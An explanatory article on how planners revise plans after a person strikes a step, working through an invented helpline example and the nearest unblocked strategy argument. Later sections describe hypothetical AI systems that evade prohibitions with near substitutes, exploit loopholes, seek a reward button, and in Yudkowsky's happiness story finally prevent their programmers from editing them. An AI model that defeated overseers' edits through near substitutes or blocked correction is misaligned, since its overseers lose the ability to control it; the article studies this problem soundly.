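# Replanning after human edits and the nearest unblocked strategy problem

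## Plans, edits and repairs, with a worked example

Replanning after a human edit means revising an AI system's plan after a person has removed, changed, added or reordered some of its steps. Researchers in automated planning, the branch of AI that works out courses of action, have studied how to repair a plan while leaving most of it unchanged. Writers on AI alignment, who ask how to make AI systems pursue what people actually want, have described one way such repairs can go wrong. A system that keeps its old objective may choose the nearest unblocked strategy, which is the option most like the forbidden one among those the prohibition does not cover.

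A plan is a set of actions, ordered where order matters, meant to bring about a goal. Each action is a step. In classical planning, the standard formal model, the state of the world is a list of the facts that hold. An action has preconditions, which are the facts that must hold before anyone can carry it out, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. The goal is a condition on the final state, for example that a package is in London. A sequence of actions is a valid plan if every action's preconditions hold when its turn comes and the goal holds at the end.

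Most goals can be reached by many valid plans. Constraints rule some of them out, often by restricting what may happen along the way as well as at the end. An objective ranks the rest, for example by fuel used or number of steps. Gerevini and Long (2006), in *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3*, extended the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), the common notation for planning problems, so that a user could write down both. Every valid plan must satisfy the strong constraints, such as a rule in a toy world of stacked blocks that a fragile block can never have anything on top of it. A plan may break soft constraints, such as a preference that all trucks end up clean, but it incurs a penalty that the user writes into the objective. In one example, three soft constraints have penalties of 10, 5 and 1. A plan that breaks the first and third scores 11 and a plan that breaks the second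 and third scores 6, so the second plan is better. A planner can therefore break a soft constraint if the gain elsewhere is large enough, but it can never break a strong one.

### Why a strike forces a revision

One step of a plan often supplies a fact that a later step needs, so removing a step puts the steps that depend on it in doubt. In *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, a mathematical treatment of broken plans, Tewari (2026) counts the lost step together with every step that depends on it, directly or through others. In a chain of five steps, the count is five if the first step is lost and one if the last is lost, and it averages three across the five possible losses. If no step depends on any other, the count is always one. These counts are a worst case, because the planner can keep the later steps if it can replace the lost step with another action that has the same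 effect.

Striking a step can also make a plan fail even if the remaining steps all still work, because together they no longer achieve the goal. The plan needs no revision only if the struck step was unnecessary.

Most research on broken plans deals with causes other than human edits. *Plan stability* (Fox, Gerevini and colleagues, 2006) gives two: the world differs from what the planner expected, or the goals change. Neither describes a person striking out a step very well. The world is as it was, the struck step would still do what the planner predicted, and the person may want the same goal as before. The change is in what the person will permit, and one struck step is weak evidence of that. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), a survey of agents built on large language models, treats a user's edits as a signal that can update the objectives, constraints and preferences an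 agent plans with. The same deletion might call for a change to any of them.

### Repair and replanning from scratch

When a plan no longer works, a system can replan from scratch, making a new plan without regard to the old one, or it can repair the old plan, changing only what it must. The word "replanning" on its own covers both. In *Plan Repair as an Extension of Planning*, van der Krogt and de Weerdt describe repair as removing actions that stand in the way and adding actions that lead to the goal. In their example, someone who plans to drive to a meeting walks to the car and finds a flat tyre. One repair keeps the drive and adds steps for fitting the spare. If the meeting is important and time is short, a better repair replaces the drive with a taxi ride.

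One reason to repair a plan is speed, since much of the old plan is usually still sound. Another is that people may have made bookings or commitments based on it. Van der Krogt and de Weerdt also suggest that a user who shares the planning with the system might more readily accept a plan that resembles the original. Fox and colleagues called this similarity between the old and new plans "plan stability". Researchers usually measure it by "plan distance", the number of actions that appear in only one of the two plans.

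"Repair" has no single agreed meaning, so a promise to repair a plan after an edit does not specify what the system will preserve. In *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared*, Zaidins, Goldman and colleagues (2025) proved that three algorithms for repairing hierarchical plans solve three different problems. A hierarchical planner breaks large tasks into smaller ones by following a library of recipes. Suppose an agent has carried out two of the three steps of a task when the last becomes impossible, and the library holds another recipe for the same task. Two of the algorithms let the agent start the task over with the other recipe. The third, Rewrite, rejects that plan because no recipe in the library yields the two finished steps followed by the new ones. Rewrite holds fixed what the agent has already done but does not try to keep the rest of the plan stable, whereas the other two try to change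 only a small part of it.

In Tewari's model, an agent may also abandon the goal and take an outside option, such as passing the problem to a human, when neither a repaired plan nor a new one is worth the effort.

### The helpline example

This invented example uses numbers small enough to check by hand. A company asks a planner to cut its customer support costs by at least 30 thousand a month. The planner must use as few steps as possible and, if two plans have the same number of steps, choose the one that saves more. In the terms above, saving at least 30 thousand a month is the goal, and the rule about steps and ties is the objective. The planner has six steps to choose from.

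| Step | What the company would do | Saving (thousand a month) |
|---|---|---|
| A | Switch to cheaper software | 8 |
| B | Close the telephone helpline | 20 |
| B′ | Open the helpline one hour a week | 19 |
| C | Publish help pages | 9 |
| D | Employ fewer night staff | 7 |
| E | Move to a smaller office | 7 |

No step depends on another, but B and B′ exclude each other because the company cannot both close the line and open it for an hour. The night staff answer e-mail, so D does not affect the telephone line.

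The planner drafts A, B and C, which save 37. Its rule allows only this plan, because no two steps save 30 (B and C come closest, with 29) and no other three save as much.

The manager reads the draft and strikes B without giving a reason. A and C can still go ahead as the planner described them, so the only problem is that together they save 17, which is 13 short. Three revisions are worth comparing.

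| Revision | Number of steps | Saving (thousand a month) | Meets the target of 30? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, C and B′ | 3 | 36 | Yes |
| A, C, D and E | 4 | 31 | Yes |
| A and C alone | 2 | 17 | No, 13 short |

The planner's own rule selects the revision with B′. With B gone, no two steps can reach 30, since the best pair, B′ and C, saves 28. Three steps can reach 30 only if they include B′. Without it, the best three save 24, and the company needs all four of A, C, D and E to save 31. The fewest-steps rule therefore selects a three-step plan with B′. Of these plans, the tie-break selects A, C and B′ because it saves the most; the others save between 33 and 35.

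The planner also reaches the same plan here whether it repairs the old one or starts again. A repair that keeps A and C has to fill a gap of 13. B′ fills it in one step, while the alternative takes both D and E, which total 14. A fresh search over the five remaining steps, under the same rule, produces the same plan.

The helpline planner chooses B′ because B is no longer on its list and B′ saves nearly as much. This isn't cunning, since the planner has no representation of the manager. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025) describes exploiting a loophole as a deliberate misunderstanding, in which an agent reads an ambiguous instruction in the way that suits its own goals. In its example, a model that wants to keep its gold rings but must give up "some" of them gives up one. To do this, the agent must represent its own goals, infer the other party's, and notice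 both that they conflict and that the wording is ambiguous. The helpline planner does none of these things.

Keeping only A and C is the most literal response to the strike, since the manager removed only B. But saving 30 was a goal, and A and C fall 13 short. *Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (2026), a comparison of methods for revising travel itineraries, puts feasibility first for the same reason. It says that keeping the parts of a trip a user has already accepted does not make up for an invalid itinerary. It would be false to present A and C as a finished repair, so if the planner returns them, it must report the shortfall. The manager can then lower the target, approve further cuts or restore B.

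### Two reasons for the same strike

When a flat tyre prevents someone from driving, nobody has objected to the drive, and nobody will object to a taxi instead. But the manager presumably struck out closing the helpline because something was wrong with it, and whether B′ has the same fault depends on what that was.

Suppose the manager struck B because customers must be able to phone. Some may have no internet access, or may call about faults that cannot wait. A line that opens for one hour a week is almost useless to them, so B′ leads to nearly the same outcome the manager struck B to prevent. That makes B′ a near substitute for B, and it defeats the edit while complying with its wording. The right revision is A, C, D and E, if the company can accept fewer night staff and a smaller office. If it cannot, the planner should report the shortfall.

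Suppose instead that a regulator requires the company to have a telephone line but has no rule about its hours, and the manager struck B only because closing the line would break the law. B′ is now a good repair, because the company still has the line and the saving is 36. A, C, D and E would also meet the target, but the company would lose night staff and office space to keep opening hours that nobody had asked it to protect.

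The draft, the strike and the options are identical in the two cases, so the planner cannot tell the cases apart from its data. A rule that always accepts B′, or always rejects it, will therefore be wrong in one of them.

### The scope of an edit

The scope of an edit is what the strike forbids. On the narrowest reading, the manager has forbidden only step B, so B′ is still available.

A strike may also forbid every step of the same kind. If the kind is "cuts to the helpline's opening hours", B′ is forbidden along with B. However, somebody has to specify the kind, because the strike alone doesn't determine it. If operators lose their jobs when the line closes, B also belongs to the kind "cuts to support staff", and on that reading D would be forbidden too.

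The strike may instead forbid an outcome, whichever step leads to it. If the outcome is that customers cannot get through by telephone, the prohibition covers B and B′. It also covers steps that leave the opening hours unchanged, such as keeping the line open all week with only one operator, so that hardly anyone gets through the queue. If the outcome is that the company has no line, B′ is permitted, even though it cuts the hours almost to nothing. A ban on an outcome is therefore not always broader than a ban on a kind of step, since it can prohibit some steps that the ban on the kind would allow and allow others that it would prohibit.

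*Planning with Qualitative Action-Trajectory Constraints in PDDL* (2022) draws a similar formal distinction between constraints on the actions in a plan and constraints on the states the plan passes through. In a small example, two actions have the same effect, so a plan using either one passes through the same states, and only a constraint on actions can allow one plan and rule out the other. But forbidding one of the actions by name leaves the planner free to get the same result with the other. A strike that covers one step, or a listed kind of step, is a constraint on actions, while a strike that covers an outcome is a constraint on states. A planner can enforce a constraint on states only if its description of the world includes the relevant fact. The helpline planner's description includes savings and step counts, but not whether a customer can reach anyone.

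An edit can also apply beyond the plan in which the person made it. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns users' corrections of AI agents into lasting rules. The system has to decide whether a correction holds for one task, one project or all tasks, and it leaves the rule inactive when the correction's meaning or scope remains unclear. This is a sensible precaution against imposing rules nobody asked for on later work. Within the helpline plan, however, the same policy would have the same effect as choosing the narrowest scope, because a planner with no rule beyond "not B" selects B′.

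## Repairing a plan with the fewest changes

The helpline planner chose B′ because its rule was to use as few steps as possible. Research on plan repair suggests a different rule, which is to stay as close as possible to the draft people have already seen. Fox and colleagues argued for this rule in 2006 and built a repair system that followed it. Whether it would have served the manager any better depends on what counts as a change.

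### Counting the changes

Saetti and Scala (2022), in *Optimising the Stability in Plan Repair via Compilation*, write the plan distance that Fox and colleagues used as

D(π, π′) = |π \ π′| + |π′ \ π|

where π is the old plan and π′ is the new one. The first term counts the actions removed and the second counts the actions added. Repetitions matter. If a van drives the same road three times in the old plan and once in the new one, that adds two to the distance.

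The main argument for a small distance is that it helps the people who use the plan. Saetti and Scala point out that people may have put considerable effort into validating the original plan, and a stable revision leaves them less to recheck. Goldman, Kuter and Freedman (2020), in *Stable Plan Repair for State-Space HTN Planning*, add that users are confused when a trivial disruption leads to a radically different plan. Both points also apply to human edits. A manager who reads A, B and C and deletes only B has already looked at A and C and left them in.

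The count is a crude measure of similarity, though, because it ignores order. A plan that does A and then B is at distance zero from one that does B and then A, even if the order changes the result. Patrón and Birch (2009), in *Plan proximity*, proposed a measure that takes order into account. It finds the longest sequence of actions that appears in the same order in both plans, allowing for gaps, and counts the actions outside it as a share of all actions in the two plans. If the old plan is A, B, C, D and the new one is Y, A, C, Z, the common sequence is A, C. Two actions are missing from the new plan and two are extra, so the result is four out of eight, or 0.5. Patrón and Birch then combine this figure with the share of facts on which the two plans' final states differ.

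The count also treats any change to an action as a complete replacement. Babli, Sapena and Onaindia (2023), in *Plan Commitment*, give the example of a driver who delivers a package by truck in five actions: load, board, drive, disembark and unload. Each action names the truck, so if another truck replaces it, all five actions count as different and the distance is 10. Changing the driver as well leaves the distance at 10. Goldman and colleagues similarly object that swapping one truck for another counts the same as swapping the truck for a vaporetto. They prefer a measure based on data compression, in which two plans are close if a compression program can store them together in little more space than one of them needs alone.

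### Starting from the old plan

Fox and colleagues based their repair system on LPG, an existing planner that works by local search. LPG holds one candidate plan at a time, usually a flawed one, and makes small changes to it until no flaws remain. A flaw is a step whose preconditions do not hold when its turn comes, or a goal that the plan does not reach. In each round, the planner picks a flaw and lists changes that would remove it, such as inserting an action that makes the missing fact true or deleting the step that needs the fact. It then estimates how much work would remain after each change and makes one of the more promising ones.

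For repair, the search starts with the old plan. Steps that still work are not flaws, so much of the plan tends to survive. A long series of small fixes can still produce a very different plan, so the repair version also penalizes departures from the old plan when it scores possible changes. Saetti and Scala call the system LPG-adapt and describe it as a search through the space of plans that takes stability into account.

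Fox and colleagues reported that repair kept plans more stable than replanning from scratch did, and could also be more efficient. Their system could not handle unexpected events while a plan was being carried out. This limit matters less for human edits, since a person reviews a draft before anyone has started carrying it out.

Goldman and colleagues repeated the comparison fourteen years later and extended LPG so that it could repair a plan interrupted midway. They used three standard test domains: Openstacks, Rovers and Satellite. In each run a random disturbance, such as a failed shipment, a lost rock sample or a loss of power, made some later action impossible or kept the plan from reaching its goal. Repair again produced plans closer to the originals, but the gain in speed was less consistent. Repair was clearly faster than replanning on Openstacks, but on the 20 Rovers problems the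 average times never differed by more than a hundredth of a second, and the Satellite results were similar. Goldman and colleagues suspect that these problems were too easy for LPG to show a difference. The evidence that repair improves stability is therefore stronger than the evidence that it saves time.

Goldman and colleagues also tested their own repair system, SHOPFixer, which treats a hierarchical plan as a tree, with large tasks at the top and single actions at the bottom. When something goes wrong, SHOPFixer finds the first task that can no longer go ahead and looks for another way of carrying out that task's parent. If there is none, it goes back to an earlier decision. It never undoes actions the agent has already carried out.

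A system's performance depends partly on how it goes back over its decisions. The simplest method, chronological backtracking, undoes the most recent decision first, whether or not that decision caused the failure. Backjumping, which SHOPFixer uses, skips decisions that had nothing to do with the failure. Zaidins and colleagues compared three hierarchical algorithms, including SHOPFixer, and attributed the differences in speed and number of problems solved partly to how the algorithms backtrack and partly to Rewrite's stricter definition of repair.

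Hierarchical repair is especially likely to produce a substitute of the same kind. Suppose the helpline planner had a task called "reduce telephone costs", with B and B′ as the two ways of doing it. If someone encoded the strike as a fact that made B impossible, SHOPFixer would go back up to that task and try B′. It would consider night staff and office space only if B′ failed.

### Finding the closest plan

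LPG-adapt searches for a plan with a small distance from the original but does not guarantee the smallest. SHOPFixer can discard more of a plan than necessary, because repairing one task also discards the existing plans for later tasks under the same parent. Guaranteeing the smallest distance requires a search for the closest valid plan, and there are theoretical reasons to expect this search to be hard.

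The aim is older than the term "plan stability". Talamadupula, Smith and colleagues note in *A Theory of Intra-Agent Replanning* that Kambhampati was already working on "minimal perturbation planning" in 1990. In 1995 Nebel and Koehler proved that, in the worst case, modifying an old plan is no easier than making a new one. Both problems are PSPACE-complete, which means that they are among the hardest problems a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows only moderately with problem size. An old plan can be useless in a new situation, and a planner may have to do a lot of work to discover that.

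Keeping as much of the old plan as possible can be harder still. A planner searching for any valid plan can stop when it finds one, but a planner searching for the valid plan closest to the old one must also prove that no closer one exists. These results are consistent with the experiments in which repair was faster, because they concern the worst case and many practical disturbances leave most of a plan usable.

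Saetti and Scala found a way to search for the closest plan with ordinary planning software. They translate the repair problem into a new planning problem in which the cost of a solution equals its distance from the old plan. The translation, which they call RESA, sets the costs as follows:

- Each action in the old plan is free, as many times as the old plan used it.
- Any action that the old plan did not use costs 1, and so does each extra use of an action beyond the number in the old plan.
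- Once the planner has finished its new plan, it must account for every action of the old plan that it left out. It does this with dummy "give-up" actions, which cost 1 each and change nothing in the world.

The new problem keeps the original goal and also requires the planner to either reuse or give up every old action. Once the planner takes a special "switch" action to start giving up old actions, it cannot resume planning. Saetti and Scala prove that an optimal solution to this problem is a valid plan at the minimum distance from the old one. The translated problem is also not much larger than the original, since its size grows only in proportion to the original's.

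Saetti and Scala tested RESA on 666 repair problems from seven domains in the 2018 International Planning Competition. They created each problem by taking a plan from the competition and changing its starting situation with one, two or five random actions. On the 318 problems for planners that guarantee an optimal solution, whether repair beat replanning from scratch depended on the planner. A standard search method with no guidance solved 189 problems by repair and 118 from scratch. Delfi1, which had won the competition, solved 229 by repair and 243 from scratch. Delfi1 examined fewer possibilities during the search itself, so Saetti and Scala suspect that it spent too long preparing the translated problems.

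Repair made plans much more stable. On the Spider problems that Delfi1 solved both ways, the average distance from the old plan was about 12 for the repaired plans and about 36 for the new ones. On Termes, the averages were 0.65 and 29. A planner that ignores the old plan can therefore change dozens of actions, most of them unnecessarily.

The guarantee holds only if the planner finds an optimal solution. Lama can return one that is good enough but not optimal. On Termes, where the old plans were very long, its repaired plans using RESA were an average distance of 1,160 from the old ones, compared with 605 for plans made from scratch. On most other domains, repair with Lama kept plans closer to the old ones than planning from scratch did.

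Saetti and Scala could compare RESA with LPG-adapt on only three of the seven domains, because LPG-adapt does not support a type of action found in the other four. On Agricola, RESA with Delfi1 averaged a distance of 14.5 and solved 14 problems, while LPG-adapt averaged 126.5 and solved 16. On Termes, both stayed very close to the old plans, but LPG-adapt solved 54 problems and RESA with Delfi1 solved only 35. Guaranteeing the fewest changes can therefore mean solving fewer problems, though it can also avoid many unnecessary changes.

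RESA replaces any costs in the original problem, so fuel, money and the number of steps no longer count unless the goal mentions them. The plan closest to the original may therefore score poorly on the original costs. The same trade-off arises when language-model agents revise travel itineraries.

### The helpline plan at minimum distance

In the helpline example, the draft consists of A, B and C, and the target is to save 30 thousand a month. The plan distances of the three revisions are easy to count.

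| Revision | Removed from the draft | Added to the draft | Plan distance | Saving (thousand a month) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and C alone | B | Nothing | 1 | 17 |
| A, C and B′ | B | B′ | 2 | 36 |
| A, C, D and E | B | D and E | 3 | 31 |

Stopping short is closest to the draft, but it misses the target, which a repaired plan must reach. Among the plans that reach 30 without B, the closest is A, C and B′. No other plan ties with it at a distance of 2, because such a plan can add only one step to A and C, and neither D nor E is enough on its own.

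In RESA's terms, keeping A and C counts as 0 changes, adding B′ as 1 and dropping B as 1, for a total of 2. Using D and E instead of B′ brings the total to 3. The fewest-changes rule therefore leads to the same plan as the fewest-steps rule, so switching from one to the other would not help protect the manager's edit.

Measuring from the manager's edited version, A and C, does not help either, because the distances become 0, 1 and 2 and the order stays the same.

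The result can be worse if the system deletes B from the draft but leaves it on the list of available actions. The original draft still saves 37, and its distance from itself is zero, so a planner that looks for the plan closest to that draft will restore B. If the planner instead measures distance from the edited plan, A and C, restoring B and adding B′ both have a distance of 1. A stability rule therefore does not enforce a strike. Somebody has to forbid B separately, which formal planning languages make possible.

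Among plans that reach the target, a rule of minimum change tends to select a near substitute like B′, and not only with the numbers in this example. When a step is struck, the plan loses whatever that step would have contributed. A near substitute often contributes almost the same things, so that single action can replace the struck step while the other steps stay as they are. Reaching the goal by a different route often takes several actions and may disturb other steps too.

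This is only a tendency, because plan distance ignores how similar two actions are. Suppose the company could also save 15 by renegotiating its insurance. A plan with A, C and the insurance step would save 32 and also be at a distance of 2. The planner would need a second rule to choose between this plan and the one with B′. If it used the original tie-break, which favors the larger saving, it would still select B′.

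A more refined measure can make the problem worse. Patrón and Birch's measure gives a better score to a plan whose final state resembles the old plan's. Suppose the planner's description of the world included whether customers can get through by telephone. They could not under the draft, could not for most practical purposes under B′, and could under A, C, D and E. The plan with B′ matches the draft here and the other plan does not, so B′ gets the better score for reproducing the outcome that the manager may have wanted to avoid.

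As with the flat tyre, nobody in these studies had objected to the old plan. It was acceptable until the world or the goals changed, so closeness to it is a sensible guide for choosing every part of the new one. When the manager strikes out B, closeness to the old plan is still a good reason to keep A and C. It is a much weaker reason to replace B with B′, because B′ is the option closest to what the manager rejected.

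### Commitments to other people

Talamadupula and colleagues reject similarity to the old plan as the main aim of replanning. They argue that planning researchers have mostly treated replanning as a way to save computation by disturbing the old plan as little as possible. They think this is a poor general model because an agent usually shares the world with others who rely on what it said it would do. They instead treat replanning as solving the changed problem under constraints from the old plan, with the choice of constraints depending on the situation.

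They illustrate this with rovers on another planet. If a rover finds a rock in its path and has to react at once, the set of constraints can be empty, and the rover plans from scratch. If controllers on Earth must approve any change, the set should contain constraints that keep the new plan similar to the old one, so that they have less to check. If the rover Spirit relies on another rover, Opportunity, to transmit its experimental results to Earth, the set should contain that commitment. Opportunity can then change everything else in its plan.

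The last case builds on a definition of commitments that Cushing and Kambhampati gave in 2005. It can lead to a very different plan from the similarity rule. A new plan can keep almost every action from the old one but drop the one that somebody else depends on, or it can keep very few actions without breaking any commitments.

Babli and colleagues give an example in which the rules conflict. Agent A plans to take a package from one city to another by van, and announces that the van will be in the second city at time 500. Agent B plans to take the van from there to a village, because trucks cannot use the village roads. Then A's driver becomes unavailable and the van turns out to be in a nearby village, but a replacement driver and a truck are available in the first city.

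Agent A has two ways to repair its plan. The replacement driver can take the truck, which needs five actions and has a plan distance of 10. Or the driver can walk to the nearby village, fetch the van and make the delivery, which needs nine actions and has a plan distance of 14. A stability rule selects the truck. Agent B then finds no van where it expected one and loses 368 units of time. If A fetches the van instead, B's plan works unchanged.

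Babli and colleagues choose the repair with the van because it has the smaller commitment distance, their measure of how much a new plan differs from the old one. They compare each action in the new plan with the most similar action in the old one. The new action gets one point for each object the two share, half a point for an object of the same type, and another point if the two are the same kind of action. The larger its share of the possible points, the smaller its distance, and the plan's distance is the average over its actions. The van plan's distance is 0.40 and the truck plan's is 0.57.

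In 60 trials with two agents in three domains, the planner produced plans with smaller commitment distances than stability-based repair did, which is unsurprising because it searched for such plans. More usefully, it could also reduce how often other agents had to revise their plans, or how much time they lost when a revision was unavoidable.

However, commitment distance measures the reuse of objects, which is only a stand-in for actual commitments. Agent A does not need to know that anyone is waiting for the van, and reusing it helps because somebody happens to be relying on it. Talamadupula and colleagues' approach is more direct, but the other agents must first tell the planner what they are relying on.

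In the helpline example, commitment distance favours B′ more clearly than plan distance does. Suppose each step applies one kind of action to one object, and the objects are all of different types, except that B and B′ both apply to the helpline. A and C are unchanged, so their distance is 0. B′ has a distance of two thirds, because it applies a different kind of action to the same object as B. The average is about 0.22 for A, C and B′, and 0.5 for A, C, D and E. The insurance plan, which tied with B′ on plan distance, now has a larger distance, about 0.33. A and C alone score 0, because commitment distance does not count omissions.

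An explicit list of commitments could give a different answer. Suppose the company has promised its customers that they can phone during working hours. If that promise were among the constraints, the planner would have to reject B′ and could choose A, C, D and E. But the promise would also have ruled out B, so it cannot have been among the constraints when the planner put B in the draft. Talamadupula and colleagues derive their constraints from the old plan and from what others expect because of it. The promise to customers is older than the draft, and the draft breaks it. The manager's striking out of B may be the planner's first sign that such a promise exists.

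## The nearest unblocked strategy argument and its replies

The manager can strike B′ too, but the planner will then revise again under the same rule. How long this continues depends on how many other steps have nearly the same effect as B. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described this pattern in a thought experiment about an AI whose programmers keep correcting it. He argued that specific prohibitions will often fail to stop a system that still has its old objective.

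### The happiness example

The thought experiment comes from *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on Arbital, a website that explained mathematics and AI alignment. Programmers give an AI the objective of making people happy. At first it organizes files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. The programmers then add computing power, which lets the AI consider new options, such as giving people heroin. They notice the plan before the AI carries it out and add a penalty of 100 to the objective whenever the AI administers heroin. The AI then becomes slightly more capable, and the same thing happens again.

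| The AI plans to | The programmers then penalize |
|---|---|
| Give people heroin | The AI giving people heroin |
| Give people cocaine | The AI giving people any drug on the current prohibited list |
| Research a new happiness drug that is not on the list | The AI forcibly giving people any psychoactive drug |
| Build a separate machine that gives people heroin | Machines in general forcibly giving people heroin |
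| Pay humans to give people heroin | Anyone giving people happiness drugs without consent, with room left for psychiatric hospitals |
| Run advertisements that persuade people to take heroin | AIs persuading people to take drugs |
| Alter people's brains to produce extreme levels of their own opiates | Nothing, because they can no longer edit the AI |

Before the last row, the AI goes back to taking out the garbage and all seems well. It then becomes capable enough to prevent further edits, and it also becomes able to alter brains, an option that none of the penalties covers.

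In every round but the last, the programmers can read the AI's plans and change its objective, so the early failures do not depend on deception or resistance. The AI plans to use drugs only because they score well on its objective.

Nick Bostrom had told a shorter story of this kind in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. As John Danaher recounts in an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, an AI with the goal of making people smile might paralyse their faces into permanent smiles. If its programmers ruled out direct interference with facial muscles, it could stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. An extract from the book, *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, describes an AI meant to make its sponsor happy. The AI gives helpful answers and earns money until it is capable enough to implant electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's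 brain. Yudkowsky's example combines both elements, with programmers who keep adding prohibitions and an AI whose options keep growing.

### The argument and its preconditions

Suppose an objective U₁ ranks option X first, and the programmers add a penalty P₁ that covers X, giving a new objective U₂. U₂ ranks the options that P₁ does not cover in the same order as U₁ did, so its top option may be very similar to X. For example, using invented scores, if U₁ gives heroin 95, cocaine 94 and telling jokes 20, a penalty of 100 on heroin reduces its score to −5 and puts cocaine first. A penalty of 1,000 would also put cocaine first, because it would still apply only to heroin.

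The next choice tends to resemble X because X scored well for its effects and similar options share most of those effects, even though U₂ doesn't measure similarity to X. In plan repair, a rule that favors the fewest changes strengthens this tendency.

Arbital lists three preconditions. One is that the system must choose by consequences, or run some other search in which blocking one option can lead to a similar option that meets the same criterion. The helpline planner does this when it compares savings and step counts. A program that only follows a fixed script does not, so if someone deletes a line from the script, the program carries on without it.

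The domain must also be so rich that no one can be sure of having described every relevant neighbour of the forbidden option. Tic-tac-toe is too small. If a program's objective penalizes playing in the centre, its designers can check every other square and confirm that none is strategically almost the same. No one can check all the chemicals and tricks that might have much the same effect as heroin. The helpline example has only six steps, so it is closer to tic-tac-toe. A manager who saw the full list could strike B and B′ together, but a real company has many more ways to make itself hard to reach by telephone.

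Finally, the designers must lack a complete specification of what people value in the domain. Chess is too complicated for human players to identify every winning move, but a chess program can have an exact definition of a won position, so its designers do not have to keep patching its definition of good play. Yudkowsky adds that a weak program could still show the pattern. If an early chess program kept throwing its queen onto the right edge of the board, banning that move might lead it to throw the queen onto the left edge instead.

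Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, similarly says in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that there is very little chance of specifying objectives completely and correctly once a system leaves the laboratory or a simulated chessboard. Yudkowsky attributes the difficulty to the amount of detail hidden in human concepts. "Poisonous" is one word, but the set of non-poisonous molecules has an extremely complicated boundary. "Low-value" may be similar, in which case "make people happy, but not in low-value ways" is very hard to convey in full, even though it sounds simple.

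As evidence that the pattern occurs in the real world, Arbital notes that when a government outlaws a profitable practice, businesses often adopt a close variant that is barely legal. Yudkowsky concedes that people obeying laws are a poor analogy for mathematical algorithms. A reader of Stuart Armstrong's post *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* gave the example of Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat that generated strategies for a naval wargame. The reader reported that Eurisko had several times found a strategy close to one that a rule change had blocked. These examples show that the pattern is possible, but not how common it is.

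A commenter on the Arbital article, whom Yudkowsky addresses as Paul, accepted most of the reasoning but doubted that it would matter. He thought it unlikely that anyone would build a system to "maximize X" with an improvised penalty for bad cases, because such a design looks doomed for many reasons. Yudkowsky suggested that their real disagreement was over whether advanced AI systems would maximize anything over a rich space of options. He expected they would, and said he would edit the article to clarify the conditions. The concern is less speculative for plan repair, since many planners search for the best-scoring plan and a step that a human deletes becomes an extra constraint.

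### Several strikes on the helpline plan

Suppose that the manager struck B because customers must be able to phone, and that the planner has two more ways to cut the cost of the phone line.

| Step | What the company would do | Saving (thousand a month) |
|---|---|---|
| B′ | Open the helpline one hour a week | 19 |
| B″ | Leave a single operator to take every call | 18 |
| B‴ | Answer every call with a recorded message | 16 |

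The company can adopt only one helpline step at a time. After the manager strikes B, the planner returns A, C and B′, which save 36. The manager strikes B′ and gets A, C and B″, which save 35, then strikes B″ and gets A, C and B‴, which save 33. The planner returns A, C, D and E, which save 31, only after the manager strikes B‴ as well.

The manager therefore needs three strikes after the original one. In general, if k near substitutes rank above the first acceptable plan and each strike removes one, the editor needs k further strikes. The editor also has to recognize each plan as a substitute. A busy manager could easily miss that B″ is one, because the line stays open all week and the queue isn't mentioned in the draft.

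The count is much higher if the planner applies each rejection to the exact plan rather than to the step. Each of the four helpline steps can be combined with any two or three of A, C, D and E. That makes 40 plans, all of which reach the target and rank above A, C, D and E. The draft is one of them, so the manager would have to reject 39 more.

If the list of steps is fixed and contains k near substitutes, the process ends after at most k strikes. In the happiness example, the list keeps growing, and if at least one new near substitute appears for each one the programmers remove, the process never ends. A planner that gets new steps from a language model may have a similar problem, even if the model does not improve.

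The manager could instead forbid the outcome by requiring that customers can reach an operator by telephone. This constraint removes B, B′, B″ and B‴ together, and the planner returns A, C, D and E at the first revision. The planner's description of the world needs to include whether customers can reach an operator, and to define this well. If the manager wrote "every call gets an answer within ten minutes", the recorded message would satisfy the constraint, and the manager would need one more strike or a better definition.

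An outcome ban works well here because saving money and answering the telephone are separate outcomes, and some plans achieve both. The happiness example is harder. The programmers broaden their prohibitions several times, but they only ban ways of producing happiness with drugs, and the AI eventually finds a way that needs no drugs. They would have to change the goal itself, because they object to a kind of happiness that the objective rewards along with other kinds.

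The argument also does not imply that the nearest option is bad. If the manager struck B only to satisfy the regulator, B′ is welcome and no further strikes are necessary. The next choice need not resemble B either, since the planner will select an unrelated step after the first strike if that step ranks above all the near substitutes. The disaster in the happiness example depends on the AI becoming too capable to edit. Yudkowsky accepts that the story might end safely if the AI kept checking every new kind of plan with its users, though he would not want to rely on this.

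### Learning what the prohibitions have in common

Armstrong proposed that a system should treat specific prohibitions as examples of a more general rule. He imagines a cleaning robot that hurries through its work and knocks over a white vase. Its owners tell it not to break white vases, and it breaks a blue one. They forbid breaking blue vases, then red, then mauve-turquoise, then black with cloisonné enamel. The robot would do better to work out what behaviour all these prohibitions are meant to prevent, and conclude that it should not break vases. Armstrong points out that even the first prohibition requires some learning, because the robot has to recognize white vases in every location and in all kinds of light.

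In the helpline example, a planner that learned in this way might need fewer than k further strikes. After the manager struck B and B′, it could infer that the manager wants customers to be able to phone, and then reject B″ and B‴ by itself. But the same two strikes fit the rule "do not cut spending on the helpline", which would exclude harmless savings such as a cheaper telephone supplier. The planner may generalise too little or too much, and more strikes of the same kind may not be enough to identify which mistake it has made.

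Armstrong's harder case begins with four unrelated prohibitions, against breaking vases, vacuuming the cat, using bleach on paintings, and obeying orders from someone who is drunk. He asks whether an AI could learn from enough patches like these that it should not imprison small children. He leaves the question open, and adds that the AI must not learn to manipulate the human instead. In a later comment he wrote that he no longer really agreed with the post, but he did not say which parts he meant.

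One reader saw grounds for optimism in neural networks' tendency to learn simple patterns before complicated ones, since "do not break vases" is simpler than a rule that mentions only certain colours. Another replied that this helps only when the intended rule is the simpler one. If people reward a system by pressing a button, the simplest explanation of its rewards may be that they come from the button, and a system that learned this would try to get the button pressed.

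### Listing what is permitted

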